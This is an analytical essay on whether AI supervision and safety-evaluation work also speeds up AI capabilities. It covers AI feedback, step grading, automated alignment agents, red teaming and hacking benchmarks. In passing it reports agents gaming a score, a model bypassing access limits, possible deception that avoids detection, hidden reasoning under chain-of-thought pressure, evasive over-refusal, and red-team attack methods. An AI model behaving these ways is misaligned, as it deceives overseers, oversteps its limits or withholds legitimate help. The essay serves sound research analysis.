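RLHF depends on people reading a model's answers, which is slow and expensive. It also gets less reliable as tasks get harder, because a labeler who can't follow a proof can't tell whether it is correct. Debate and other elaborate schemes for using AI to help judge answers have had little success so far, but simpler ones have spread. Models now judge other models' answers, grade their reasoning and run experiments on how to align them.

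Anyone who trains a model wants a cheap and accurate way to judge its outputs, whether the aim is a safer model or a better product, so it is hard to improve AI supervision without also helping people who only want more capable AI.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic had trained its earlier assistants to be harmless using workers' comparisons of answers, and the workers had rewarded evasive ones. The assistants often refused to discuss controversial subjects, and after one objectionable question they could give stock refusals for the rest of the conversation. *Constitutional AI* describes an attempt to train an assistant that explains its objections instead, without human labels for harm. People contributed only 16 short principles on harmlessness, which the researchers called a constitution, and a few worked examples.

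Training started with a model that had learned only to be helpful. In one example, a user asked for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The researchers told the model to point out what was harmful about its answer, and it replied that hacking invades the neighbor's privacy and may be illegal. They then told it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advised against the hacking. They did this with about 183,000 provocative requests, most of them written by a language model. The model revised each answer four times, using a randomly chosen principle each time. The researchers then fine-tuned a base model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

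The next stage works like RLHF, except that a model replaces the human labeler. It reads two answers to a harmful request, together with one of the principles, and chooses the less harmful answer. The reward model is trained to match the first model's probability that an answer is better, such as 70%, which worked much better than treating every choice as certain. It was trained on about 183,000 of these AI judgments on harm and 135,000 human judgments on helpfulness.

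Workers found the resulting assistant less harmful than an equally helpful one trained on human labels, and it was almost never evasive. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the older method because the researchers had told these workers to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one, whereas workers had no such instruction when they provided the human labels. Too much training also made the new assistant preachy, and it could be overly harsh or add boilerplate telling users they were valued and cared for.

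The experiment didn't make the model more capable. Training for harmlessness made it slightly less helpful, a small alignment tax. The capability externality came from the method, because nothing in the second stage is specific to harm. A developer can change the principle and use the same procedure to produce comparisons about clarity, style or usefulness without hiring new labelers.

### AI judgments as training data

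Capability researchers soon took an interest. Hunter Lightman worked on OpenAI's MathGen team, which was trying to make language models better at mathematics. In his talk *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, Lightman (2023) cited Constitutional AI when asked about AI-generated data, and wondered whether GPT-4 could grade mathematical reasoning in place of people. He thought the evidence was inconclusive. Models can already recognize violent answers fairly well, but his team often found that a base model would label an obvious mathematical mistake as correct.

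By January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek was using AI to judge helpfulness, which Anthropic had left to people. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company had its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare pairs of answers to users' questions. The model judged each pair four times with the answers in random order, since a judge may favor whichever answer comes first. DeepSeek kept only clear preferences and made sure the winning and losing answers were of similar length overall, so that the reward model wouldn't just learn to reward long answers. This produced 66,000 comparisons.

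DeepSeek used the resulting reward model in the last stage of training, along with rewards for correct answers in mathematics and code. During that stage, R1's score on ArenaHard, a test of how well a model answers difficult user requests, rose from 75.6 to 92.3. This is a large gain, but it probably overstates the improvement a user would notice. ArenaHard is also scored by an AI judge, and DeepSeek had used the test's prompt format to make the comparisons for its reward model, so R1 may partly have learned to write answers that such judges score highly. DeepSeek used the preference rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because R1 could start exploiting the reward model's mistakes if trained on them for longer.

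AI feedback would almost certainly have come without safety researchers, probably within a year or so. Any company that used RLHF already had a language model and a pipeline for comparisons, and it was paying people for every label. The method mostly depended on models becoming good enough, and Anthropic's own tests showed that ordinary language models were getting close to human-trained reward models at picking the better answer.

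AI feedback did bring safety benefits. Outsiders can inspect a short list of principles much more easily than tens of thousands of private labels. DeepSeek also has V3 check suspicious conversations against 11 written standards. On DeepSeek's own safety test, this reduced R1's unsafe answers from 25.2% to 8.5%, but refusals rose from 5.6% to 27.3%. Using an AI judge as a filter clearly makes a model less useful, which may be why companies are keener to use one to produce training data.

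### Grading each step

Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes. Its answer, 1/4, is correct, but the method is invalid. Outcome supervision rewards this solution because it grades only the final answer, while process supervision grades each step and marks the crossing-out as a mistake.

Safety researchers had a serious reason to prefer grading steps, because a model that learns only from outcomes may reach them in ways people would never approve of, and its overseers may not notice. Grading the steps rewards the model for reasoning that people endorse. In 2022, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two methods on grade-school mathematics and found similar accuracy.

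OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model and much more feedback. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues had people label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to high-school competition problems from the MATH dataset. The labelers, many of them graduate students in mathematics and physics, marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake. To get more from each label, the researchers mostly showed them wrong solutions that the current reward model rated highly. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way worked about as well as using 2.6 times as much data.

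The trained reward model estimates the chance that each step is correct and multiplies these chances together. A ten-step solution with 98% confidence in every step scores 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. If confidence in one step falls to 30%, the score drops to 0.25. A version of GPT-4 wrote many solutions to each test problem, and the researchers submitted the highest-scoring one. They compared this method with using a reward model trained on final answers and with taking the most common answer.

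| How the answer was chosen | MATH test problems solved | Recent science and mathematics exam questions solved |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 69.6% | 61.3% |
| Reward model trained on final answers | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Reward model trained on steps | 78.2% | 72.9% |

The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grading steps. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, using the large step-grading model instead of human labelers. Step grading did better at every amount of data they tried. Part of its advantage came from no longer rewarding correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. They think the rest came from learning exactly where a solution goes wrong.

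### Was the alignment tax really negative?

Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision has a negative alignment tax and hoped this would encourage other developers to adopt it. They argued that it is inherently safer because it rewards reasoning people approve of, but they tested only whether the final answers were correct, which measures capability and not alignment. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) lists process supervision among ways to enhance a finished model and puts the improvement at about 8%, the relative difference between scores of 72.4 and 78.2.

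This gain also came from elicitation. The researchers trained only the reward model, which judged the solutions, and deliberately left the model that wrote them unchanged. The reward model often picked out correct solutions to problems that the writing model solved only a few percent of the time. This is useful, but a company selling the system would have to pay for many attempts at every question.

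Whether the alignment tax was negative also depends on what else the money could have bought. One commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that alignment spending that raises capability still has a positive tax if the lab could have raised capability more cheaply in some other way. Step grading, for example, needed roughly a million labels from people who could follow competition mathematics, while a computer can check final answers almost for free.

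Safety also wasn't the team's main purpose, and Lightman discussed alignment only near the end of his talk. But Jan Leike, one of OpenAI's leading alignment researchers, co-wrote the paper, and its introduction gives safety reasons for the method. It is fairest to call the work dual-purpose, though it would probably have gone ahead for its capability benefits alone.

### Did step grading lead to reasoning models?

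In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics exam, it solved 74% of problems on the first try, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. *The case for a negative alignment tax* calls o1 the strongest evidence so far that rewarding each reasoning step improves both capability and alignment. If so, a technique with a safety rationale led directly to one of the biggest capability advances since ChatGPT.

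OpenAI has never published o1's training method in enough detail to confirm this. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) credits large-scale reinforcement learning and doesn't mention grading individual steps. A model can reason in steps without being rewarded for each one. The announcement also mentions a "learned scoring function", which chose among 1,000 attempts at each AIME problem and raised the score to 93%. That closely resembles the 2023 experiment, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the function scores steps or whole answers.

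*The case for a negative alignment tax* also cites o1's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. GPT-4o scored 0.22 on one hard jailbreak test, and an early version of o1 scored 0.84. But OpenAI attributes the safety improvements to teaching the model safety rules and how to reason about them, so this result isn't evidence for step grading either.

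The evidence of a link through people is better. OpenAI credits Lightman, Vineet Kosaraju, Karl Cobbe and Ilya Sutskever as foundational contributors to o1's reasoning research, and all four co-wrote the 2023 paper. They surely learned things from the earlier project that helped with o1. But Lightman's account suggests that the method changed. In an interview, Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, he recalls a model trained in the new way beating all the "bespoke systems" his team had built for mathematics. The model had also started noticing its own mistakes and backtracking, which he had doubted he would ever see a language model do.

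DeepSeek's experience shows that step grading wasn't necessary. The company trained a model called R1-Zero with rewards only for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. The model attempts each question 16 times, and the training algorithm scores each attempt against the others:

score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the reasoning in the correct attempts more likely, without anyone judging whether that reasoning was good. If all 16 attempts fail, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so it must already have some chance of answering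 correctly.

R1-Zero went from solving 15.6% of AIME problems to 77.9%. It too learned to check its work and try other approaches without human examples. DeepSeek also tried step-level reward models and found that their benefits didn't justify the extra computing. Steps in general reasoning were hard to define, and judging whether one was correct was harder. AI labels could be unsatisfactory, and human labels were too expensive to scale up. The model being trained also learned to exploit the reward model. DeepSeek still found step-level models good at choosing among finished answers, as OpenAI had done with one in 2023. It also warned that its failures didn't prove the approach couldn't work.

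Researchers have since found cheaper ways to label steps. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) lists several that use Monte Carlo estimation, in which a model finishes a solution many times from a given step and the label reflects how often it gets the right answer. This removes the need for human labelers, but it also removes much of the safety rationale, because the label no longer measures whether a person would approve of the step.

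The safety argument about chains of thought has partly reversed. Lightman and colleagues wanted to reward models for reasoning that people endorse. A year later, OpenAI argued that people can monitor a model's thoughts only if the model is free to express them unaltered, and that developers therefore shouldn't train user preferences or compliance with company policy into the chain of thought. A model that learns to make its reasoning look acceptable may learn to hide the reasoning that isn't. Grading arithmetic steps is much less likely to cause this than grading expressions of intent, but both influence the text that overseers rely on.

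DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its chains of thought, so DeepSeek added a reward for sticking to one language when it trained R1. This made the reasoning easier to follow but slightly lowered performance, which is a small positive alignment tax.

### Judging work that has no answer key

Rewarding a model for correct answers helps little with work that a computer can't easily check, such as essays, business plans or safety research. DeepSeek calls this an open problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that rewards for outcomes alone may not be enough for subjective tasks such as creative writing.

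Scalable oversight is meant to solve the same problem. One approach is to train critique models, which point out flaws in another model's work so that a person or a reward model can judge it better. The critiques in *Constitutional AI* were an early and fairly weak example. They were often inaccurate or exaggerated, and large models did about as well when they rewrote the answer without critiquing it first. *Constitutional AI* kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to see.

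Critiques are obviously useful for capability research too. OpenAI's step-grading experiment showed that GPT-4 could learn to recognize mistakes it still made when writing solutions, and Lightman wanted to use this ability to improve its solutions. Before the experiment, the researchers had trained their large models on extra mathematical text, including about 500 million tokens of data on grading critiques.

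Capability researchers have since made progress on the problem for their own reasons. In 2025 an OpenAI model earned a gold-medal score on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants write full proofs that a computer can't grade by comparing a final answer with a key. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the researchers used general methods and showed that reinforcement learning can work on tasks that are hard to verify. One of them, Alex Wei, said in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* that he belonged to MathGen, the team behind the step-grading paper.

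Companies will probably build graders for proofs, code and reports whether or not safety researchers help, but they may be satisfied with graders that are right often enough to improve the product. Safety researchers need graders that still work when the model is more capable than its overseers and might be trying to mislead them. Work on this harder problem has the best claim to be safety research, because customers won't necessarily notice if nobody does it.

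### Models as alignment researchers

The most ambitious way to use AI for supervision is to have it do alignment research. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever proposed this at OpenAI in 2023, and Anthropic published two sets of results in 2026.

The April experiment used a small, weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. The weak model stands in for humans, who may one day have to supervise systems smarter than themselves. Researchers measure success by how much of the gap between the two models the training recovers:

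gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best possible score − teacher's score)

Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days refining four methods from earlier work and recovered 23% of the gap between the teacher's score and the score the student could reach with perfect supervision. A team of Claude agents then worked for five more days and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 for each hour an agent worked. For example, if the teacher scored 60 and the student could reach 80, recovering 23% of the gap would give the student a score of 64.6, and recovering 97% would give it 79.4. According to The Decoder, there were nine agents, each with its own workspace, and they shared a forum and could submit their results to a server for scoring.

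This is an impressive result on a narrow task. The agents worked for 800 hours, while two people working eight-hour days for a week would have put in about 110. The agents also had a clear score to improve, and Anthropic reports that they sometimes gamed it in unexpected ways. Most importantly, The Decoder reported that the gain vanished in production. Because the agents improved a small test model but not a real one, they have saved people some work but haven't yet made anyone safer.

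The later experiment was closer to what an AI company needs. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 that trained models to stop showing ten faults, such as deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. The agents worked on one fault at a time and improved safety scores without lowering capability. On deception, their best method still worked on a model 4.5 times larger and in long conversations unlike the original test. It also beat ideas from experienced human researchers. Guidance from such researchers didn't improve the agents' results.

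In an early test on a commercial model, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples. The resulting model's alignment scores were close to those of the released model. Published training recipes for open models use 100 to 1,000 times as much alignment data. But the researchers trained against ten known faults and measured only those ten, so they warn that the finding doesn't apply to alignment as a whole.

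The experiments show that agents can do useful alignment research when someone has already turned the problem into a score. Anthropic considers this kind of automation already practical and thinks the bottleneck is shifting to designing good tests. It also predicts that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision, which hasn't been found yet, would let agents start on problems that nobody can score directly. A model that deceives people only when it is confident of not getting caught could do very well on a deception test, and agents working to raise the score would have no reason to notice.

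*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) proposes more demanding tests. Researchers could give agents the notes and code from halfway through a finished research project, then compare the agents' progress with the original team's. Non-experts could also work with agents on research problems that have already been solved, to find out which ways of working together and checking results lead to correct answers. These tests would give much better evidence of whether an agent can be trusted with unsolved problems.

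### Would this speed up AI as well?

A common objection is that alignment research takes almost the same skills as capability research. Both kinds of researcher read papers, write training code, choose data and decide which experiment to run next. The agents that reduced deception did so by training a model to score better on a benchmark, and companies improve a model's coding the same way. General AI research agents are also improving. *ResearchGym* (2026) tested an agent based on GPT-5 (2025) on problems from recent AI papers, and the agent occasionally beat the published human result in its best runs.

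If safety researchers help build better automated researchers, companies can use those systems to build more capable AI, which can do better research still. Richard Ngo points out in *What just happened?* that Christiano himself argued this self-improvement would ramp up gradually. Ngo thinks this implies that early speedups in AI progress compound. A safety project that brought automated research forward by a few months could therefore have a much larger effect than its direct results suggest.

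Anthropic argues that as AI begins to build itself, alignment research has to use automation to keep up. Suppose that at today's speed, dangerous AI is ten years of research away and making it safe would take eight. If automation makes only capability research five times faster, dangerous AI arrives in two years, with six years of safety work still to do. If safety research also becomes five times faster, it finishes in 1.6 years, before dangerous AI arrives. Safety researchers who refuse to use the tools would fall behind without slowing anyone else down.

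This is a strong argument for using automated researchers, but a much weaker one for helping to build them. The agents in Anthropic's experiments were based on general Claude models, which the company was developing anyway, and using such a model on an alignment problem doesn't by itself make it a better researcher. But a research task with a reliable score is also what a developer needs to train a better one with reinforcement learning. Developers could use the environment, data and baselines that Anthropic released from its April experiment for this training, as well as the tests that *Automated alignment is harder than you think* proposes. Anyone who publishes such material has to weigh how much it helps other safety researchers against how much it helps train general research agents.

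Equal access to automation may not speed up safety and capability research equally, either. In the example above, suppose automation can't shorten two of the eight years of safety work, because they involve watching how deployed systems behave or getting governments to agree on rules. The safety work would then take 3.2 years, while dangerous AI would still arrive in two. Automation also works best on problems with a clear score. Capability research has many such problems, while Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

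*The case for a negative alignment tax* reports a survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, in which about 70% disagreed that research with some chance of advancing capabilities should not be done. Their view is reasonable for much of the work in this section, since companies wanted AI feedback and better graders anyway. Applying it to automated research is riskier, because even a small speedup could compound and the safety benefits still depend on solving problems that nobody knows how to score.

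## Red teaming and tests for dangerous capabilities

Before a company sells a model or lets it do research with little supervision, someone has to find out what harm it might do. Safety teams do this in two ways. In red teaming, people pose as hostile users and try to make the model misbehave. In a capability evaluation, they measure what the model could do if someone tried hard to use it for something dangerous. If a chatbot refuses every request to break into a computer, the red team has found no fault. A capability evaluator still wants to know whether the model could break in, because somebody may steal the model or find a way around the refusals.

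Red teaming and tests for dangerous capabilities overlap in practice. *STAR* (2024), a paper on red-teaming methods, adopts an industry definition of red teaming that covers harmful capabilities as well as harmful outputs. But their side effects differ a lot. Red teaming mostly yields examples of bad behavior, which developers can use to train the behavior away. Evaluating capabilities requires being good at getting difficult work out of a model, a skill every AI company wants.

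### Attacking chatbots to find their faults

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) used one model to look for faults in another, a chatbot based on Gopher. Gopher generated 500,000 questions for the chatbot, and a smaller model checked the replies for offensive content. It flagged 18,444 replies, or 3.7%.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the question-writing model for drawing offensive replies. Its success rate rose above 40%, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible worked so well. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, like the one in RLHF, the questions were about as varied and effective as those that paid human attackers wrote. The researchers also got the chatbot to recite memorized training data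 and to give out real phone numbers as its own.

At Anthropic, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) collected 38,961 attacks from 324 American crowdworkers for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. These workers attacked models of three sizes, each in four versions: a nearly plain model; one prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless; one that wrote 16 replies and kept the least harmful; and one trained with RLHF. The workers thought about 35% of their attacks had succeeded.

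Ganguli and colleagues report that RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other versions showed no such trend. This finding calls for some caution because it rests on scores from the same reward model that the RLHF models were trained to score well on. The workers who attacked the models also rated their own success, and those ratings showed no clear trend with size. A prompt that had reduced toxicity in earlier tests made little difference against people who were actively trying to defeat it. Keeping the least harmful of 16 replies worked best overall, partly by making the model evasive.

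This kind of red teaming doesn't seem to have made models much more capable. Bai and colleagues used the workers' judgments to train Anthropic's assistants to be harmless, which probably made them slightly less helpful. The commercial benefit came from making models fit to release, since potential harms often kept developers from deploying language models, as Perez and colleagues wrote.

Ganguli and colleagues also noticed that none of their workers had asked a model to write a program for a cyberattack, though the models had learned some Python. When a worker asked for instructions to build a bomb, the researchers couldn't be sure the worker knew enough to judge the answer. Evaluators need experts and harder tests to measure dangers like these.

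### Getting the most out of a model

A low score on such a test can mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers didn't know how to bring it out. The result can depend on the scaffold, which is the software around a model that lets it, for instance, search through files, run code and try again. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of one set of software problems with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one, so a test with only the early scaffold would have underestimated what GPT-4 could do.

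A model can find many more security flaws when it gets repeated attempts. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) describes tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on CyberGym, a set of security flaws in real open-source programs. With one attempt and a limit of $2 per flaw, the model reproduced 28.9% of the known flaws. With 30 attempts, at a cost of about $45, it reproduced 66.7%. It also found previously unknown flaws in 5% of projects with one attempt and in over 33% with 30.

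If a model has the same chance p of succeeding on every attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 5% and k at 30, this gives 79%, far more than the 33% Anthropic found. So the model must have had a decent chance of succeeding on some projects and almost none on others. An evaluator can't work out the success rate over 30 attempts from the single-attempt rate and has to run the extra attempts.

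Evaluators can also train a model not to refuse. Anthropic did this with a copy of Claude Mythos Preview, the hacking-capable model it withheld from general release in April 2026, and then tested whether the copy could secretly carry out a side task. The copy did no better than the original, which suggests that hidden refusals weren't lowering the original's score.

All this is elicitation, and product teams could use most of the same techniques, but there is little sign that they learned them from safety evaluators. OpenAI credits the improvement in scaffolds to outside developers and says that people assessing risk must keep up with it. Making repeated attempts was also a known technique by 2021, when OpenAI's WebGPT was choosing the best of 64 drafts.

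Evaluators tend to get less out of a model than a determined customer would. Outside testers of Mythos Preview found that its hacking performance was still improving when they reached their limit on how much text it could process, so Anthropic calls their results a lower bound. A company that sells a model to millions of people has far more time, money and feedback to learn what it can do than evaluators do.

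### SWE-bench Verified

An evaluation can advance capability in another way, by giving developers a score to raise. The best-documented example is SWE-bench, which began as an academic test released in 2023. It is a collection of real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a report and the project's code and has to fix the bug. Hidden tests then check that the bug is gone and that nothing else has broken.

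OpenAI tracks catastrophic risks under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. It used SWE-bench as one measure of the risk that a model could act without human control, because a model that can do software engineering unaided is closer to being able to do so. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* likewise lists a hard subset of the later, cleaned-up version of SWE-bench among its tests of whether the model could do AI research by itself.

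The original SWE-bench understated models' abilities because many of its tasks were unfair. To pass one, a model had to produce a warning message whose exact wording the bug report never mentioned. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewing each, and dropped the 68.3% that at least one reviewer thought seriously flawed. In August 2024 it published 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified, and GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the old test to 33.2% on the new one. Some tasks in the new test were easier, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

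Making a test of a dangerous skill fairer also improved it as a test of a skill that companies sell. OpenAI writes in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that the benchmark had become a standard metric for the release of leading models. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, and OpenAI wanted to know why progress was so slow.

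OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve reliably in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound task and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%, so the leading models could raise their scores only a little more by solving sound tasks.

Some models were also solving tasks partly from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. To find out how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and a version of GPT-5.2 over as many as 15 turns, an approach much like that of Perez and colleagues. All three models reproduced details of some tasks or their solutions. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a harder test, SWE-bench Pro. It has since estimated, in *Separating signal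 from noise in coding evaluations*, that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken too.

OpenAI's safety staff may have sped up progress in AI coding by removing impossible tasks from the test, which helps developers see whether their models are improving. Suppose two-thirds of a benchmark's tasks are impossible, and a new training method raises a model's success on the others from 40% to 50%. The overall score rises only from about 13% to 17%, which developers could easily mistake for luck. Without the impossible tasks, they would see the full ten-point gain. OpenAI also helped build software that made the test easier to run.

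But SWE-bench already existed, outside developers were already competing on it, and any large lab could have paid 93 people to clean it up privately. Companies also had strong reasons to want models that write good code. The cleanup probably brought progress forward by months at most, and perhaps by much less.

OpenAI later built and publicly released two tests that are harder to defend as harmless. MLE-bench (2024) has AI agents compete in 75 past machine learning competitions from the website Kaggle. PaperBench (2025) has them reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers from scratch. Both measure whether AI can do AI research. Early warning of that ability is very valuable, but it is also the ability a lab would most want to improve if it wanted to speed up all its other work. Few ordinary customers need to reproduce a research paper, so without safety researchers, public tests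 of this kind might have taken longer to appear than a good coding test would have.

### Has a lab trained toward a safety test?

A safety test loses much of its value if developers train a model on it. OpenAI found that models had been trained on material from SWE-bench Verified, but this appears to have been accidental. The test's bugs and their fixes come from public code, which many developers use for training, and OpenAI doesn't accuse anyone of deliberately teaching a model the answers.

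In its risk assessment for Mythos Preview, Anthropic says that it built no copies or near-copies of its alignment tests to train on. It also removes public test sets from its training data by searching for marker text that their creators put in them. When it finds a fault, it uses one set of data to train the fault away, a separate simple test to check progress, and separate audits to judge the finished model.

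Test results still influence training indirectly. Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took reckless actions during internal use, such as bypassing access limits, and Anthropic added training tasks that penalized this. It designed those tasks to differ from its tests and considers the risk of overfitting low. Anthropic also admits that it mistakenly let the software that assigned rewards see the model's chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, which may have made the model better at keeping secrets.

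Neither company describes any deliberate training on a safety test. This is limited reassurance, because Anthropic is vouching for its own conduct, and only for tests of alignment. Other labs may behave differently, and a lab has good commercial reasons to train hard for coding tests whether or not a safety team also uses them.

In the closest documented case, Anthropic had tracked Claude's hacking skills for years as a possible danger, and in 2025 it openly set out to improve some of them.

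### Teaching Claude to defend software

Criminals were already using Claude. Anthropic caught one user running a large extortion scheme that would previously have taken a team. Spies had also used Claude in operations that included attacks on telecommunications companies. Anthropic concluded that monitoring such users wasn't enough and that it should make Claude more useful to defenders.

A small research team trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 to find security flaws, fix them and test for weaknesses in simulated networks. The team avoided skills that clearly favor attackers, such as writing malware or using advanced methods to turn flaws into working attacks. Sonnet 4.5 matched or beat Claude Opus 4.1, a larger and more expensive model released two months earlier, on many security tasks. On Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, Sonnet 4.5 did better with one attempt than Opus 4.1 did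 with ten.

The stated purpose of this research was safety, but Anthropic raised the capability deliberately, so the gain can hardly be called a side effect. It is much harder to tell how much the team contributed. Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of the Cybench puzzles when given ten attempts, compared with 35.9% for a model from February 2025. But Anthropic doesn't report how a version without the special training would have done, and it says that Claude's earlier hacking skills were byproducts of making a generally useful assistant.

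The team's distinction between attack and defense is also thin, because attackers and defenders both have to find a flaw before they can exploit or fix it. Fixing flaws is the skill that clearly favors defenders, and the model was still weak at it. When it wrote fixes for known flaws, a grader that was also Claude judged only 15% of them equivalent to the human-written fixes, although some of the others may have worked too.

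### What caused the jump in Mythos Preview

Six months later, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that it said could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

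Anthropic attributes these abilities to the model's "strong agentic coding and reasoning skills", meaning its general ability to write code and work through long tasks alone. The newsletter article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* goes further and reports that Anthropic didn't train the model on security tasks at all. That is a little surprising, because the company said in October that it would keep improving Claude's skills for defenders, and some of that work may have carried over into the new model. Anthropic also has some interest in this explanation, because it implies that its safety staff didn't create the danger.

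The pattern of results still suggests that the defensive training didn't cause the jump. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, Mythos Preview scored 83% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67%. The gap was far wider on ExploitGym, where a model has to turn known flaws into working attacks. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks within two hours and Opus 4.6 on 15. If the defensive training had caused the jump, we would expect the largest gains in finding flaws, which the 2025 team had worked on, and not in exploitation, which it had avoided. The comparison isn't perfect, because a score of 67% leaves less room to improve. But Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the public evidence, also found a real jump in exploitation, about seven months ahead of the trend, while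 it was unclear how much the model had improved at finding flaws in practice.

So the defensive work probably had a modest effect on what Mythos Preview could do. General coding ability is worth a lot of money, and every leading lab was trying to improve it. A model with these skills would have arrived at about the same time even if Anthropic had never tried to help defenders.

Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench puzzles Anthropic gave it, in each of ten attempts, so the company no longer considers the benchmark informative. Researchers then built harder benchmarks, including ExploitGym, which came from four research institutions with contributions from security researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Another, ExploitBench, breaks an attack on a browser component into 16 steps and checks each one automatically. On its 41 flaws, Mythos Preview gained full control of the component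 21 times. No other model did so in the standard setup, although one did twice with its own private scaffold.

Automatic checks on 16 steps are very useful for measuring danger, and they would be just as useful for training. A model rewarded only for final results, as DeepSeek's R1-Zero was, learns nothing when every attempt fails, but a reward for each step would let it learn from partial progress. Cheng and colleagues describe using the benchmark only for testing, but anyone who publishes such a test has to consider who else might train models on it. Anthropic has released the code and data for a third benchmark, in which models steal simulated money by exploiting flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that control cryptocurrency.

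### Delayed releases and public warnings

The evaluations of Mythos Preview also affected how Anthropic released it. Cheng and colleagues say one of the main reasons Anthropic limited the release was that the model could build complete attacks. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to about 50 organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. It committed up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and the company was adding about 150 more organizations.

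This is strong evidence that a capability evaluation can give defenders more time, though in this case it wasn't much. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against misuse, about two months after announcing Mythos Preview. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models with these skills to be widely available within 6 to 12 months whatever Anthropic did. OpenAI was also finishing a similar model for a limited group of companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Skeptics quoted by Epoch AI point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, and that its launch didn't cause a catastrophe.

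Two months can still matter a good deal to someone who maintains an operating system. But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody fixes it, so the count of 10,000 overstates the benefit so far. Restricted access also became a business. After using their free credits, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. In October, Anthropic moved them into a larger program with three levels of access for security professionals.

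Outside evaluators have less to gain from a sale. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. Around 2024, the best models could still barely complete beginners' tasks. In 2026 the institute confirmed that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when directed to. In another outside test, the model completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours, but it failed in a simulation of industrial equipment. These simulations lacked many of the defenses a real company would have, so the results are alarming mainly for small organizations with poor security.

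The institute also publishes estimates of how fast these skills are growing. According to The Decoder, the institute's estimate of the doubling time fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026, which raises the implied yearly growth from almost threefold to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reported in 2025 that the length of software tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate had been doubling about every seven months.

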